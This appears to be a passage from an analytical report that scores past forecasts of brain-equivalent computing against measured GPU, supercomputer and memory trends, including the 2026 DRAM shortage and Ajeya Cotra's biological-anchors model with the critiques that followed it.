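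The same choice probably raises growth in the spending-weighted series, in which the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending at the end of 2025. If Epoch AI scored that chip at 8 bits, the fitted growth would fall from 49% to about 40% a year, which is well inside the published range and almost the same as the MIT result. A reasonable estimate is therefore about 40% a year, or a doubling every two years, for AI arithmetic at a fixed low precision, and about 30% a year for 32-bit arithmetic.

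### The memory bottleneck

A processor can work only on data that has reached it, and most of a GPU's data sits in separate memory chips. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between those chips and the processor. In the MIT data, memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 5% to 8% a year, while 16-bit speed per dollar grew 41%. At these rates, from 2007 to 2025, speed per dollar would grow about 470-fold and bandwidth per dollar two- to fourfold.

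Nvidia mainly addressed this with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a much wider connection to the processor than ordinary graphics memory. The first Nvidia GPUs to use it, in 2016, moved 732 gigabytes a second, compared with 333 for the best GPU of the previous design. But GPUs with HBM are much more expensive, so they move only slightly more data per dollar than GPUs with ordinary graphics memory.

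How much memory bandwidth limits a chip depends on the program. Multiplying two large matrices uses each number many times, so a chip can come fairly close to its peak speed. A language model answering a single user must fetch a large share of its stored numbers again for each word it writes, and the GPU may spend most of its time waiting for them. Lower precision also helps, because the same bandwidth carries four times as many 4-bit numbers as 16-bit ones. Still, for programs limited by memory, progress per dollar has been much closer to 5% or 8% a year than to 41%, so a forecast based on peak speed will give dates that are too early.

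### The 2026 memory shortage

Memory then became much more expensive. In late 2025, demand from AI data centres outran the supply of DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer and phone. The market research firm IDC called the shortage unprecedented in *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025). NAND flash, which stores files while a device is off, also ran short. Rojas (2026) reports in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* that three companies make almost all of the world's advanced memory, and that all three stopped prioritising ordinary computers. The price of the laptop chip in the title had set a record nineteen months in a row.

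Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026) reports estimates from the research firm TrendForce that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, after rising 45% to 50% in the previous quarter. Average prices for all DRAM, including HBM, would rise 80% to 85%, after rising 50% to 55%. By either measure, prices would nearly triple in six months.

DRAM prices kept rising. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reported that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, although shipments had grown only about 4%. The average price must therefore have risen to about four and a half times its level a year earlier. In Farmer and Lafond's data the price of DRAM normally fell by about 36% a year, so this rise reversed more than three years of typical price declines. It missed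 the trend by about five times the typical yearly variation, far more than their method would lead a forecaster to expect.

The effect on AI chips is harder to measure. HBM is a major component of every leading model, and Del Sozzo and colleagues expect the shortage to widen the gap between arithmetic and memory. But Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete, so its 49% figure predates most of the price rise.

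Phones and computers have become more expensive as a result. In December 2026, IDC forecast that the average smartphone price would rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682 (Gangwar, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, 2026). It expects shipments of phones priced below $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Average PC prices rose about 20% over the first three quarters of 2026, and IDC expected fourth-quarter prices to be 34.8% higher than a year earlier, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价*, 2026).

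In December 2025, with the shortage already under way, IDC expected PC prices to rise 4% to 8% in 2026, according to Thurrott's *IDC Says Global Memory Shortage Could Tank PC and Smartphone Sales*. By the spring it had raised the forecast to 18.3%, which was still too low.

### Did $1,000 of personal computing become dearer?

Average prices exaggerate the rise for any one buyer. When manufacturers drop their cheapest models, the average goes up even if every remaining price stays the same, as an IDC analyst pointed out in Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026). Average prices can also understate the rise, because some manufacturers have kept the same price but put less memory in the device.

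The US government's consumer price index avoids much of this because its statisticians adjust for changes in quality. Its category for computers also covers monitors, printers and smart speakers, so memory prices only partly affect it. In the version for wage earners, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Wage Earners and Clerical Workers*, the category fell from 155 in January 2005 to about 34 in January 2026, an average of 7% a year.

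Computer prices stopped falling in 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* shows them rising 4.6% between December 2025 and March 2026. Some of that was a recovery from a low December, since March prices were only 0.4% above those of September 2025. Prices edged up in the spring, dipped in June, then climbed again. In October they rose 0.5%, less than in July, August or September, according to the Bureau's *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026). Smartphone prices rose 1.4% in October, the largest monthly rise on record.

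The bureau could not publish a twelve-month change because a government shutdown had stopped it from collecting prices in October 2025. The monthly changes compound to put prices in the computer category at least 3% above their September 2025 level. At the old pace, they would have been about 7% lower.

So $1,000 bought less personal computing at the end of 2026 than a year earlier. The loss was a few per cent by the official index, and probably much greater for machines with a lot of memory. Taken at face value, the 20% rise in average PC prices cancels about two years of progress at the 9% annual rate of ordinary processors since 2015. Cheap machines were still on sale, and Gangwar mentions holiday offers of laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory for under $500. But IDC doesn't expect the memory shortage to ease before the second half of 2028, and two of its analysts, Ubrani and Reith (2026),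 thought a return to 2025 prices unlikely even after that.

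## The dates of 1988 to 2005 set against actual machines

Most of the years named in forecasts made between 1988 and 2005 have passed or are close, so the hardware half of those predictions can now be checked. The forecasts concern the world's fastest supercomputer, whose speed is a matter of public record, and the computer that $1,000 buys. The second is harder to pin down because the best value now comes from AI chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The conversions, shortfalls and projected dates that follow are this report's own calculations from published figures.

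### From chip prices to $1,000

Epoch AI's average for AI chips at the end of 2025, in bit-operations (operations times the bits in each), converts in three steps:

1. A dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second.
2. $1,000 therefore bought 1.4 × 10^15.
3. Dividing by 16 gives about 9 × 10^13 operations per second at 16-bit precision.

The average for early 2023, 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per dollar, becomes 3.5 × 10^13 operations for $1,000.

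The 2025 figure is slightly too high, because it seems to use the 4-bit speed of Nvidia's GB300. Correcting for this would lower it to about 7 × 10^13. The price also covers only the chip module, while most forecasters meant a whole computer.

Consumer prices in the United States roughly doubled between 1998 and 2025, so the $1,000 in a 1998 forecast is about $2,000 in 2025 dollars. The scores below use 2025 dollars without adjusting the forecasts for inflation. Adjusting them would cut the shortfalls of forecasts made between 1997 and 2005 by 40 to 50%.

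### The scorecard

Supercomputer speeds in the table are 64-bit operations per second on Linpack, a benchmark in which the machine solves a large system of linear equations. The $1,000 figures are peak 16-bit operations per second from the average AI chip. Shortfalls are for the end of 2025 unless the table gives another date.

| Forecaster and year | Target, in operations per second | Promised for | Outcome |
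|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $10 million | before 2010 | 2004, for about $6 million |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14, fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 | June 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17, fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 | June 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16, fastest supercomputer | by 2010 | June 2013 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $1,000 | by 2030 | early 2023 or before |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 for $1,000 | 2020s | 1.1 times short |
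| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 | about 2023 | 570 times short in early 2023, 230 times at the end of 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^19 for $1,000 | 2030 | 230,000 times short |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^17 for $1,000 | early 2030s | 1,100 times short |
| Joy, 2000 | 10^15 (a million times a personal computer of 2000) | 2030 | 11 times short |
| Bell and Gray, 1997, "safe" | 10^13 (100,000 times a personal computer of 1997) | 2047 | early 2023 or before |
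| Bell and Gray, 1997, trend | 10^18 (10 billion times a personal computer of 1997) | 2047 | 11,000 times short, but on schedule |

### Supercomputers came close to schedule

The TOP500 list has ranked the fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 1.37 × 10^14 operations per second in TOP500's *June 2005* (2005). TOP500's *Highlights* (2005) for November put it at 2.8 × 10^14, when it was still the only machine above 10^14. Both dates are early in Bostrom's range of 2004 to 2008. eWeek reported at the time that the machine was nearly three times as fast as the average human brain, which is true only on Moravec's estimate of the brain. On Kurzweil's estimate of 2001, Blue Gene/L had a seventieth of a brain's capacity.

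IBM projected that a Blue Gene machine would perform about 10^15 operations per second by around 2005, a figure that Bostrom and Kurzweil both repeated in 2000 and 2001. Blue Gene/L reached a little over a quarter of that speed.

The date when computers reached 10^17 depends on whether one counts peak or measured speed. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical peak of 1.25 × 10^17 in June 2016 but reached 9.3 × 10^16 on Linpack, according to SC16 (2016), a supercomputing conference. The American machine Summit was the first to pass 10^17 in a measured run, at 1.22 × 10^17 in June 2018, when TOP500 (2018) announced it as the new leader. Both years fall within Bostrom's range of 2015 to 2024, as does June 2020, when Japan's Fugaku passed 2.5 × 10^17, the figure his multiplication should have given.

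Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the brain's computing power by 2010. Scientific Computing World reported a record of 1.76 × 10^16 floating-point operations per second in November 2012, just under his figure for the brain. TOP500's *June 2013* (2013) lists China's Tianhe-2 at 3.39 × 10^16, nearly double that record. Supercomputers therefore passed his figure about three years later than he predicted, which is a small error for a growing quantity.

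Bostrom's ranges worked because he gave dates for doubling times of 12 and 18 months, and the actual doubling time fell between them. His starting machine, in December 1997, ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. From that speed, the record doubled every 14 months until mid-2005, then every 16 months until mid-2018.

Growth has since slowed. The Chinese machine LineShine took first place in June 2026 with 2.2 × 10^18 floating-point operations per second (TOP500 (2026)), a doubling time of 23 months since Summit. Much of the longer-run growth also came from building bigger machines. LineShine is about 7,800 times as fast as Blue Gene/L, but its 13.8 million cores are about 105 times as many as Blue Gene/L's processors, so each core is roughly 75 times as fast as a Blue Gene/L processor.

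### Moravec's near hit and Kurzweil's miss

Moravec set two targets for a $1,000 machine, 10^13 and 10^14, to be met by the end of the 2020s. AI chips had passed the lower one by early 2023, seven years ahead of schedule. At the end of 2025 they were within 15% of the higher one, or past it after allowing for inflation since 1998. Without that allowance, growth of 37 or 49% a year would have taken them past it in the spring of 2026.

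Kurzweil's 2023 date failed by a wide margin. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a 2025 essay from Letters from Prometheus, reaches a similar verdict using data from Kurzweil's own 2024 book, which put the best machine of 2023 about two orders of magnitude below the 10^16 he had predicted. Choosing different units does not change this result. Kurzweil said he was counting the simple sums inside neural networks, which AI chips are built to do. But even if every bit-operation counted as one of his calculations, $1,000 at the end of 2025 would have bought 1.4 × 10^15 of them, a fourteenth of what he needed.

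Kurzweil's and Moravec's predictions differed for two reasons. Kurzweil thought a brain needed 200 times as much computing as Moravec estimated, and he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. On his fitted curve, $1,000 buys Moravec's 10^14 calculations per second in 2016, about ten years before AI chips offered that much for the price. That ten-year error comes from his growth rate alone.

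Kurzweil's prediction for 2030 is further from being met. In 2001 he wrote that by then it would take "a village of human brains", around a thousand of them, to match $1,000 of computing, or 2 × 10^19 operations per second. To reach that from the end of 2025, price-performance would have to double more than four times a year.

### A graphics card, a processor and an instruction

Big companies buy most AI chips, so what an ordinary buyer can get for $1,000 needs a separate test. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top consumer graphics card, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999. Its ordinary cores peak at 105 trillion operations a second at either 32 or 16 bits, and its Tensor Cores do about four times as many at 16 bits. AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X, a 16-core desktop processor, went on sale in August 2024 for $649. The last row of the table assumes that each of its cores completes three instructions per clock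 step at the chip's base speed of 4.3 GHz.

| What $1,000 buys | Operations per second | Against Moravec's 10^14 | Against Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip, 16-bit peak | 9 × 10^13 | 1.1 times short | 230 times short |
| RTX 5090, ordinary cores, peak | 5 × 10^13 | 1.9 times short | 380 times short |
| RTX 5090, Tensor Cores, 16-bit peak | 2 × 10^14 | passed | 95 times short |
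| Ryzen 9 9950X, 32-bit peak | 7 × 10^12 | 15 times short | 2,900 times short |
| Ryzen 9 9950X, instructions | 3 × 10^11 | 310 times short | 63,000 times short |

The last two rows describe the same chip. A single instruction on this processor can multiply 16 pairs of numbers and add 16 more, which counts as 32 operations on a specification sheet. Programs made of comparisons, jumps and look-ups don't benefit from this, and Moravec's MIPS figures covered instructions of every sort. A GPU has thousands of identical units, so it is even more specialized for this kind of repeated arithmetic.

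Moravec knew about this problem. He wrote that Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer when playing chess, but that the machine's general-purpose power was about 1,000 MIPS. He thought a universal machine might use "ten or more times the resources" of one built for a single task.

AI chips are specialized in the same way, so the figure of 10^14 operations applies only to matrix arithmetic. That covers far more than chess, because neural networks use matrix arithmetic for vision, speech and language. But if Moravec's forecast means a general-purpose computer, ordinary processors are about 300 times too slow to meet it. They have improved by 9% a year since 2015, and at that rate closing the gap would take another 67 years.

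### Joy's million and Bell and Gray's 60%

Joy expected personal computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, which ran at about 1,000 MIPS. His target was therefore 10^15 operations per second. At the end of 2025, $1,000 of AI chips offered about 88,000 times the speed of a personal computer of 2000. At Joy's rate of one doubling every 18 months, the gain should have been about 140,000-fold, so AI chips were only a year behind his schedule. They would need to improve 63% a year to meet his date. At 49% a year they would reach his target in 2032, and at 37% in 2033. Ordinary processors would take far longer, since they have gained only about 300-fold.

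Bell and Gray made two forecasts for 2047. Specialised chips have kept to the bold one, while ordinary processors are a little below the cautious one, which Bell and Gray called safe. The bold forecast extended 60% annual growth, which implies a gain of about 740,000-fold by the end of 2025. AI chips had gained about 880,000-fold over the 100 MIPS of a 1997 personal computer. The cautious forecast assumed a 450-fold gain by 2010 and then 16% a year, or about 4,200-fold by 2025. The Ryzen processor's instruction rate is about 3,200 times that of the 1997 machine.

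Staying on the bold path until 2047 would take growth of 54% a year from now on, which is at the upper end of what Epoch AI's data suggest. Bell and Gray's estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^15, is the same as Joy's target, so AI chips also reach it in 2032 or 2033, about when Bell and Gray's trend implied.

### Memory fell behind

These scores measure only speed, but Moravec also estimated the brain's memory. He assumed that most memory sits in the synapses, at about one byte each, so 100 trillion synapses hold 10^14 bytes, or 100,000 gigabytes. He was reassured that his memory and speed estimates matched the ratio long found in computers, about a megabyte of memory for every MIPS. Bostrom relied on the same ratio, one byte for each operation per second. He concluded that memory was unlikely to be the bottleneck and predicted only when computers would match the brain's speed.

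That ratio of memory to speed did not last. An Nvidia GB300 has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, about one byte for every 10,000 operations per second. Epoch AI's figures imply a price near $40,000, so $1,000 buys about 7 gigabytes. That is about 1/14,000 of the 100,000 gigabytes in Moravec's estimate for the brain, and about 1/1,400 of the 10,000 gigabytes in the estimate that Bell and Gray quote. Reaching 100,000 gigabytes would take about 350 GB300 chips and cost roughly $14 million, not including the servers. In 1998 Moravec thought that nobody would spend $20 million on a machine to imitate one person.

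The industry roadmap behind Bell and Gray's forecast was also too optimistic about memory. It called for 8-gigabyte memory chips in 2010, but in 2025 the largest chips sold for ordinary memory modules held 4 gigabytes. Flash and other cheaper kinds of storage could hold the brain's 10^14 bytes, but they deliver data far too slowly to keep a fast processor supplied.

### Kurzweil's 2030s and 2045

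According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil's 2005 book predicts that $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year, AI chips would reach that level in 2043. They would reach it in 2048 at 37%, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and in 2039 at 66%, the top of the range.

| Target for $1,000 | Kurzweil's date | At 49% a year | At 37% a year |
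|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^16 | 2023 | 2039 | 2043 |
| 10^17 | early 2030s | 2043 | 2048 |
| 10^26 | mid-2040s | 2095 | 2114 |

The second row matters most for his argument. With the trillion dollars of annual spending he assumed, the computing power produced in a year would match that of all human brains in 2043 or 2048, around the time he expected it to be a billion times greater.

Spending has been growing quickly, though, and could bring the date forward. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2025 add up to about $196 billion of AI chips with a combined peak of 1.5 × 10^22 operations per second at 16 bits, about 1/6,500 of Kurzweil's figure for all human brains. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) repeats Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, annual production would reach 10^26 operations per second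 around 2035, only a few years late. But with price-performance growing 49% a year, buyers would have to spend about $28 trillion that year, nearly the whole annual output of the United States. Growth in spending can therefore make up for a shortfall in price-performance for a few years, but not for decades.

For 2045, Letters from Prometheus guesses that $1,000 will buy at most 10^19 operations, and more likely 10^15 to 10^16. The likely range looks too low, because it requires growth of only 14 to 28% a year from the 2025 level. AI chips have been improving by 37 to 49% a year, which would give between 3 × 10^16 and 2 × 10^17 if that continued. Reaching 10^19 would take growth of 85% a year.

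### Which doubling times held

No trend in the scorecard kept a 12-month doubling time. Supercomputers came nearest, doubling in speed every 14 months until 2005, helped by growing budgets. Forecasters who assumed 18 months were much more accurate. Between the 100-MIPS personal computer of 1997 and the AI chips of 2025, the speed that $1,000 buys doubled about every 17 months.

A good deal of that agreement was luck. The speed of ordinary processors, measured in instructions, doubled only about every 28 months over the same period. The rest of the gain came from moving the work to chips that do one kind of arithmetic in bulk and at low precision. At the end of 2025 that switch gave a factor of about 275, or eight doublings, which is 12 years of progress at the 18-month rate. Moravec in 1998 and Joy in 2000 expected new kinds of component, such as quantum devices or molecular electronics,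 to continue the trend, while Bell and Gray extended the existing one. None of them based a date on graphics chips. Their dates held up because a one-time change of hardware made up for a slowdown they had not forecast. Another such change would be needed for their dates in the 2030s and 2040s to hold.

### The requirement nobody can score

A chip's speed can settle whether 10^14 operations per second arrived on time. It cannot settle whether 10^14 was the right target. Moravec wrote up his first estimate, 10^12, in 1974, and Bostrom's upper figure from the Blue Brain simulation was 2 × 10^19. Here is what the spread does to the date on which $1,000 would match a brain:

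| Estimate of the brain | Who used it | At 49% a year | At 37% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Moravec, 1988 | by 2023 | by 2023 |
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998; Kurzweil, 2024 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 10^15 | Cochrane, 1996 | 2032 | 2033 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 | 2037 | 2041 |
| 10^17 | Bostrom's upper figure, 1998 | 2043 | 2048 |
| 10^19 | Kurzweil's detailed simulation, 2005 | 2055 | 2062 |

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote the fullest review of the question in 2020 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He compared several methods, including counts of signals between neurons, comparisons with the retina like Moravec's, and the physical limits that the brain's energy use sets on its computing. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%.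 Moravec's first figure and Carlsmith's upper one differ by nine orders of magnitude, or thirty doublings, which would take about half a century at 1.7 years each.

Bostrom noted in 2005 that researchers who had reproduced the early stages of human hearing in software estimated about 10^14 for a whole brain, which agrees with Moravec's figure from the retina. But both of these lower estimates are based on the processing of raw sensory signals and provide little information about the cortex, where the later stages of thought take place.

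Revising the estimate of the brain's computing power can also change how accurate a past forecast looks. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil estimates it at 10^14 calculations per second. The hardware that $1,000 bought in early 2023 fell short of that by only a factor of three, which makes his date look nearly right. The forecast still missed, because he had not yet lowered the figure when he made it. But any such verdict depends heavily on a quantity that nobody has measured.

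### Hardware parity and the arrival of capable AI

Blue Gene/L passed 10^14, but the event the forecasts were meant to predict did not follow. In the same October 2005 note that recorded the machine, Bostrom wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred, and he repeated the point in March 2008. AI that could hold a conversation, write software and do a good deal of expert work came in the early 2020s, more than 15 years after the first supercomputer reached Moravec's figure and a few years before $1,000 of AI chips did.

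The timing only loosely fits Moravec's claim that AI follows affordable hardware. Budgets and published estimates of the brain's computing power vary so widely that "parity" could fall anywhere between the early 2000s and the 2060s, and almost any date for capable AI would be within that span.

By November 2026 the largest machines were going to AI, whereas Moravec had expected physicists to keep them and AI to wait for cheap ones. The TOP500 list gained only 27 new systems, the fewest since it began, and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes this to hardware going to AI data centres. ITPro gives the two largest of those sites a combined capacity of 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, which is about 2 × 10^21 operations per second at 16 bits. LineShine reaches less than 10^19 even at reduced precision.

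Moravec was closer on how the machines would divide the work. In 1998 he predicted that big computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would learn from large sets of examples, and that manufacturers would then copy the finished programs into many smaller machines. AI companies now train models on giant clusters and run copies for customers, much as he described, but the clusters are far larger than he predicted. The two biggest sites average about 10 million times the computing power that $1,000 buys.

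## 2020 to 2026: new forecasts for the 2030s

Moravec, Kurzweil and the others tried to predict when a machine could run as fast as a brain. Since 2020, forecasters who rely on computing trends have mostly tried to predict when somebody could afford to train a machine as capable as a person. In training, a neural network adjusts its parameters (the numbers stored inside it) by working through examples, which takes far more computing than answering one question afterwards. Forecasters measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of operations, rather than the number per second. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took roughly 10^23 FLOP.

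### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known forecast of this kind in a long draft of 2020, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She wanted the year in which an AI project could first afford to train "transformative AI", a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out her method, which comes down to five steps:

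1. Estimate how many FLOP the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. The result is a wide spread of possibilities, each with a probability.
2. Lower the estimate every year, since better algorithms do the same job with less computing.
3. Estimate how many FLOP a dollar buys in each year.
4. Multiply that by the most anyone would spend on one training run.
5. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that this money would cover.

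In the first and hardest step, Cotra treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computing had gone into "training" it. She gave six answers, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized network, feedback within 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
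| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | feedback within about 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | all the computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

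The horizon is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it has helped. Cotra called it her largest source of uncertainty, because nobody could calculate it or estimate it from a trend. The evolution anchor is even cruder, since it assumes about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each computing on average as much as a nematode worm.

Even the lifetime anchor includes a large adjustment. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 operations per second performs 10^24 operations over that period. Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency. She judged the algorithms of 2020 to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, plus or minus one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, the commenter David Schneider-Joseph points out that she got this figure from comparisons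 such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given about the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they are weak evidence about algorithms in 2020.

### From anchors to years

For the other steps, Cotra extended trends. The price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. Spending on a single training run would jump to about $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output.

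These round figures show how the trends combine for 2045:

1. Cotra put a dollar's worth of computing at 10^17 FLOP in 2020. Ten halvings of the price make it 10^20.
2. Doubling every two years from 2025 would take the budget to $1 trillion, which is over the cap. If the US economy grows 3% a year, the cap is about $440 billion.
3. That money buys 4.5 × 10^31 FLOP.
4. Ten halvings of the requirement make this worth 4.6 × 10^34 FLOP at the algorithms of 2020, a little more than the medium-horizon anchor needs.

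Cotra's full calculation gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

In 2022 she moved her own median forward to about 2040, with a 15% probability by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her most important reason was that AI might need to automate only AI research, not every science, before progress sped up sharply, which reduced the model size and horizon it would need. She thought the price trend for computing had roughly held, so faster chip progress was not a reason. However, she concluded that she had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly ten times, equal to about eight years of progress at the rate she had assumed. She expected the new numbers to be volatile too.

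### What happened to her trends

Epoch AI has since measured the quantities that Cotra had to guess.

| Growth per year | Cotra's assumption | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.5 times since 2023 |
| Money for the largest training runs | 1.4 times from 2025 | 3.5 times |
| Computing in the largest runs | 1.9 times | 5 times since 2020 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3 times |

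Her price trend was close to the rates that GPU studies have found. Her budget forecast was close for 2025 but much too low for later years. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train, less than half her figure for that year. But a budget that starts at $400 million and grows 3.5-fold a year overtakes her forecast within about a year.

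Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, traces it to one study of image recognition. In that study, the best program of 2019 needed 44 times less computing than the best program of 2012 to reach the same score, a halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time because researchers could aim directly at that score, which nobody can do for a transformative model. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part. Later work found that progress looks up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 program was an easy task. Even the unadjusted 16 months would have meant that efficiency grew only 1.7-fold a year.

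*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says Cotra expected computing, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, against a measured 10.7-fold. Her long-run assumptions imply about 2.5-fold. The 3.6 may be a mistake, because it is also the blog's figure for growth in computing alone. The next table gives the year in which the largest training run would reach each anchor's median, first on Cotra's trends and then if adjusted computing grew 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3 onwards. It leaves out her limits on algorithmic progress, which would delay the later dates in the middle column.

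| Anchor | On Cotra's trends | On measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2037 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2040 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2054 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2070 | 2038 |

The dates for the anchors span 43 years on her trends and 13 on the measured ones, so an error in the estimated computing requirement shifts the forecast less on the measured trends. The lifetime anchor already looks wrong, since training runs passed it around 2025 without transformative results. The later dates in the right-hand column assume that the growth seen since 2020 continues well into the 2030s, which is doubtful.

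The retrospective also reports that Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident. Cotra used a range of values for the requirement but single values for the price and algorithm trends. A range for the algorithm trend would have assigned more than 8% probability to the years before 2030.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

In the 2021 dialogue that criticised Moravec, Yudkowsky made the same argument against Cotra's forecast. An imaginary Open Philanthropy presents its median of 2050, and he replies that it has repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity. He argues that the computing power needed to build AI depends on what researchers know. They will use the most efficient method available at the time, and nobody in 2020 could describe the method of 2040. He adds that widening the error bars doesn't help if the central estimate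 measures the wrong thing.

Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress implies a gain of about 50-fold between 2006 and 2021. He pointed out that the methods of 2006 should then have been able to match any AI of 2021 by using 50 times as much computing, which he thought absurd. He is supported on this point by later measurements, which show that Cotra's rate was much too low.

He also cited Platt's law, the joke (from the Charles Platt whom Vinge mentioned) that strong AI is always thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050 was thirty years ahead.

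In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, read Cotra's date as a soft upper bound. He argued that once the brute-force method becomes affordable, either somebody uses it or somebody has already found a cheaper one, so new discoveries can only bring the date forward. He quoted Cotra making the same point, though she adds that her model probably overstates the chances in the first few years, when data or regulation could still cause delays. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* makes the same case to sceptics. Karnofsky also thought that past forecasts fitted Platt's law only loosely, and that Moravec's dates looked impressive beside the common view that nothing of the kind was close.

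The bounding argument is sound if scaling up existing methods works at all, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a network with GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. That was wrong, since models descended from it have kept improving with scale for six years. But an upper bound leaves open how much earlier the event might come. Karnofsky thought such a large claim needed stronger proof, so his median was about 2060, later than the date he called a bound.

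Yudkowsky had also argued that the date would come before 2050, because either the current method would succeed soon or people would find a better one in the meantime. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that he was right about the direction, because the current method succeeded. Platt's law has also stopped fitting the forecasts. Cotra's median was thirty years away in 2020 and eighteen in 2022, and the 2025 forecast discussed below was five years away.

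Another critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, argued that Cotra's model depended on Moore's law lasting for decades. If chips stopped getting cheaper in 2035, a dollar would then buy only 64 times as much computing as in 2020, and on Cotra's other assumptions the medium-horizon anchor would move from 2044 to about 2053. On the measured trends, the date hardly changes, because the largest training runs reach the anchor before chips stop getting cheaper.

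### Spending takes over from cheaper chips

The growth in computing used to train leading language models comes mostly from higher spending, unlike the growth that earlier forecasters extrapolated. Epoch AI finds that this computing has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.5-fold, which together increase computing about 5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for three-quarters of the growth, as developers use more chips at once and run them for longer.

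Falling prices let the same budget buy more computing each year, but spending can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year once the money runs out. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $400 million in early 2025 to about $210 billion in early 2030 and pass 1% of US output later that year. Cotra expected budgets to reach that limit in the early 2040s. Once they do, growth in training computing drops from 5-fold a year to about 1.5-fold plus whatever economic growth adds, and the next 10,000-fold increase would take more than twenty years instead of six.

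Companies' total spending on computing is following a similar path. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. It estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing 3-fold a year and Anthropic's 4-fold. If Anthropic's spending kept growing at that rate, it would pass $2.5 trillion a year in late 2029. Total spending can rise further than the cost of a single training run because part of it goes to serving customers, whose fees can cover that part. But no company has ever had annual revenue on the scale of $2.5 trillion.

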